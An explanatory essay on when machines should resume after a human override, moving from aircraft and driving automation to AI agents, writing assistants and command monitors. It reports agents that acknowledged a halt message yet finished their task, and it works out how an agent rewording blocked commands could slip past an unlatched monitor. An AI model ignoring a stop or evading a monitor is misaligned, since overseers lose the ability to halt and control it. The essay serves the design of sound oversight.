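Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, has argued for decades that people should not always have the final say. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), he concluded that it is "not wise to stick to the principle" that a human must be in control.

Inagaki's clearest example is an engine failure during takeoff. Pilots should stop if the airplane is below a speed called V1 and continue otherwise, because above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin braking. The alert may be false, and other events, such as a burst tire, can feel like an engine failure. Inagaki used a mathematical model of these errors and their consequences to show that the pilot should decide when the airplane is far below V1, and the computer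 should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. In experiments, displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" helped pilots, but they were more accurate when the computer could take over.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. Under "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", the wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it. The chances of preventing an accident are

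hard: P(the computer detects the lane change) × P(it detects the danger)

soft: the same product × P(the driver gives up the lane change).

Hard protection therefore always prevents at least as many accidents. But the formulas don't include how rare dangerous lane changes are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 lane changes are dangerous, the computer is right 95% of the time at each step, and 80% of drivers give up when the wheel stiffens.

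| | Dangerous lane changes prevented | Safe lane changes opposed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hard protection | 90 of 100 | about 4,700, which the driver can't complete |
| Soft protection | 72 of 100 | about 4,700, which the driver can complete with more force |

Hard protection prevents 18 additional dangerous lane changes but also blocks thousands of safe ones, and in a few of those the driver may be swerving around something. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. The two researchers suspect that people welcome help with something they have failed to do but resent being stopped from doing something they want to do, and they suggest letting the driver take back control, as soft protection does.

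All this supports a machine's first intervention more strongly than a second one after an override. An automatic brake acts because the driver seems not to have noticed the danger, which is less likely once the driver has overridden the brake. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that works on the same basis. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

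MCAS is a counterexample to giving the machine more authority than that. It too did something the pilot seemed to have failed to do, lowering the nose because its sensor indicated an approaching stall. Inagaki and Sheridan allow for wrong readings, but they consider each occasion separately, whereas a stuck sensor is wrong every time. Repeatedly returning control to the machine can also make people perform worse. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between a person and a computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

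### Counting overrides

Herrmann proposes that an organization count overrides over weeks to decide whether to reconfigure a system. Software could also count them over minutes to decide whether to resume. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose several activations in a row have the same cause, so either all of them are right or all are wrong. The chance that they are wrong starts at 1%. People override 90% of wrong activations and 10% of right ones, which makes an override nine times as likely if the activation is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each override multiplies the odds by nine:

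odds that the activations are wrong after *n* overrides = (1/99) × 9ⁿ.

Write *p* for the chance that they are wrong, *H* for the harm if the system wrongly returns, and *L* for the loss if it wrongly stays off. The system should resume only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *p* × *H*,

in other words, only if the odds of being wrong are below *L*/*H*.

| Overrides so far | Chance that the activations are wrong | If harm and loss are equal | If the harm is ten times the loss |
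|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | resume | resume, but only just |
| 2 | 45% | resume | stay off |
| 3 | 88% | stay off | stay off |

If the harm is more than eleven times the loss, one override is enough for a lasting stop. The original MCAS far exceeded that ratio, because the harm was a crash and the loss was a change in how the column felt. If the loss is a hundred times the harm, the system should keep resuming until the fifth override.

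A designer can also use the model to decide how much evidence should bring a system back. After three overrides, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 that the activations are wrong. If the harm from a wrong activation equals the loss from missing a right one, new evidence would have to be more than 7.4 times as likely if the system is right as if it is wrong. If the harm is ten times the loss, the evidence would have to be more than 74 times as likely. A self-test that 95% of healthy systems and 5% of faulty ones pass has a ratio of 19, which meets the lower standard but not the higher one. A five-second wait usually doesn't provide enough evidence to meet either standard.

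The return of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, followed this pattern on a larger scale. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the model, citing a way around its safeguards, and the company withdrew it for everyone. Perez describes how access returned in stages, ending on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the method. The classifier was evidence that the stated reason for the stop had been addressed, but not that every other way around the safeguards had been blocked.

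This calculation overstates the chance of a fault if people don't judge each activation afresh. If they repeat their last decision half the time, a second override is 95% likely when the activation is wrong and 55% likely when it is right, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.7. The chance of a fault is then 21% after three overrides, not 88%, and it passes 50% only after six. If people always repeat their first decision, the chance stays at 8% however often they override. The New York doctors who dismissed nearly every repeated drug alert may have been repeating an earlier decision, or they may have been right each time, and a count of dismissals can't show which.

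The person may also be mistaken. Suppose a disoriented pilot overrides 60% of correct activations and 90% of wrong ones. Three overrides then raise the chance of a fault only to about 3%. Software that used the original numbers would calculate 88% and switch off a protection that was almost certainly correct. Counting more overrides would make this worse. The designer needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a second person.

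Counting overrides also delays a lasting stop. If wrongly resuming is as harmful as wrongly staying off, a faulty system acts three times before it stays off, which is tolerable if it only beeps.

### Three AI systems

For AI systems, a designer also has to decide what the person has refused, since it could be this act, this kind of act or the whole task. These are possible defaults for three cases:

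| | What the person refused | What justifies resuming | Who can allow it | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to stop deleting files | this kind of act, everywhere | permission to delete particular files | the user | a lasting notice that deletion is off, and a list of what has gone |
| A writer rejects an assistant's suggestion | this act, and after several rejections this kind of act | a rewritten sentence, or a request from the writer | the writer | a list of the suggestions that are off |
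| An engineer overrides a monitor that blocked a command | this one block | the end of that command | nobody needs to, because the monitor returns by itself | the exception, and when it ends |

Suppose an agent is freeing up space on a laptop when the user writes "stop deleting my files". The agent can still list the largest folders, because the user hasn't cancelled the whole task. But the stop applies to all the user's files, not just the one the agent was about to delete, and to other ways of destroying them, such as overwriting. A lost file may be irreplaceable, while a full disk is usually a nuisance, so the harm from deleting a file could easily be more than eleven times the loss from leaving the disk full. A single message should therefore be enough for a lasting stop. If the disk later reaches 99%, the agent can ask again, but it shouldn't resume deleting without permission.

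The agent should not treat a general "continue" as permission. Some software automatically sends agents back to work when they stop early. In *Unfinished-Bench (2026)*, a test of whether persistent agents break rules, the software could do this up to six times per task. It sent the prompts where the user's messages normally go, but marked them so the agent wouldn't mistake them for the user insisting or giving permission. Without such a mark, a program could in effect lift a stop a person had imposed.

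The stop also shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt message partway through a routine server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials. When the message appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. When the surrounding software ended the run itself, the stop worked in all 120 trials, across six models. For the laptop, this means blocking the delete commands as well as telling the agent about the ban.

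Munirathinam's signal format has fields for a reason, a scope and an expiry time. These suit the laptop well, with the scope set to all deletion and the expiry left blank. The format also lets an agent finish the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. An agent could therefore complete a half-finished file transfer, but not clear out the last few temporary files.

With the writing assistant, either mistake does little harm. An unwanted suggestion takes a second to dismiss, and a missing one may leave a clumsy phrase. If the writer declines a change from "whilst" to "while", the assistant should not suggest it again in that sentence unless the writer rewrites the sentence. The writer may still want the change elsewhere, for instance outside a quotation.

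If a writer declines a suggestion in three different sentences, the assistant can reasonably stop offering it, because those decisions are closer to independent than three rejections in the same place, which may be one decision repeated. The assistant should stop sooner if such suggestions are often unwanted. If half of them are, one rejection raises the chance that this one is unwanted to 90%. Schmidt and Herrmann ask that users be able to tell a short-term change from a lasting one, so the assistant should say that it has turned the suggestion off and offer to undo this. Software updates should not change that setting.

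The monitor is different because protection returns when it resumes. Suppose it blocks an agent's command to delete an old database table, and an engineer who planned the deletion overrides the block. The exception should cover that command and then end, much as a reactor's bypass does. If missing a dangerous command is a hundred times as bad as blocking a safe one, even four overrides in a row don't justify switching the monitor off. The engineer may also have relied on the agent's own explanation of why the command was safe, which makes the override weaker evidence that the monitor was wrong.

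The block itself is also a stop, and it should last longer than the exception. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)*, an overview of systems that take over from an unsafe controller, distinguishes two designs. An unlatched system gives control back as soon as the dangerous condition clears. A latched system keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a set time or a person's decision after assessing the problem. The paper's aviation example is a ground-collision system that holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

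An unlatched monitor, which blocks a command but lets the agent continue, is poorly suited to an agent that can reword the command and try again. If the monitor catches each attempt independently with 95% probability, an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A monitor that suspends the agent after the first block keeps the chance at 5%. The agent should stay suspended until an authorized person has read the command, and neither the agent nor its helpers should be able to lift the suspension.

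Suspending the agent after every false alarm would soon annoy the engineers, and they might look for a way around the monitor, as the refinery operators did with their timer. So the designer could reserve the latch for commands that can do serious damage. If engineers keep making an exception for the same command, they should change the monitor's rule for it, and someone who doesn't depend on the agent finishing its work should approve the change.
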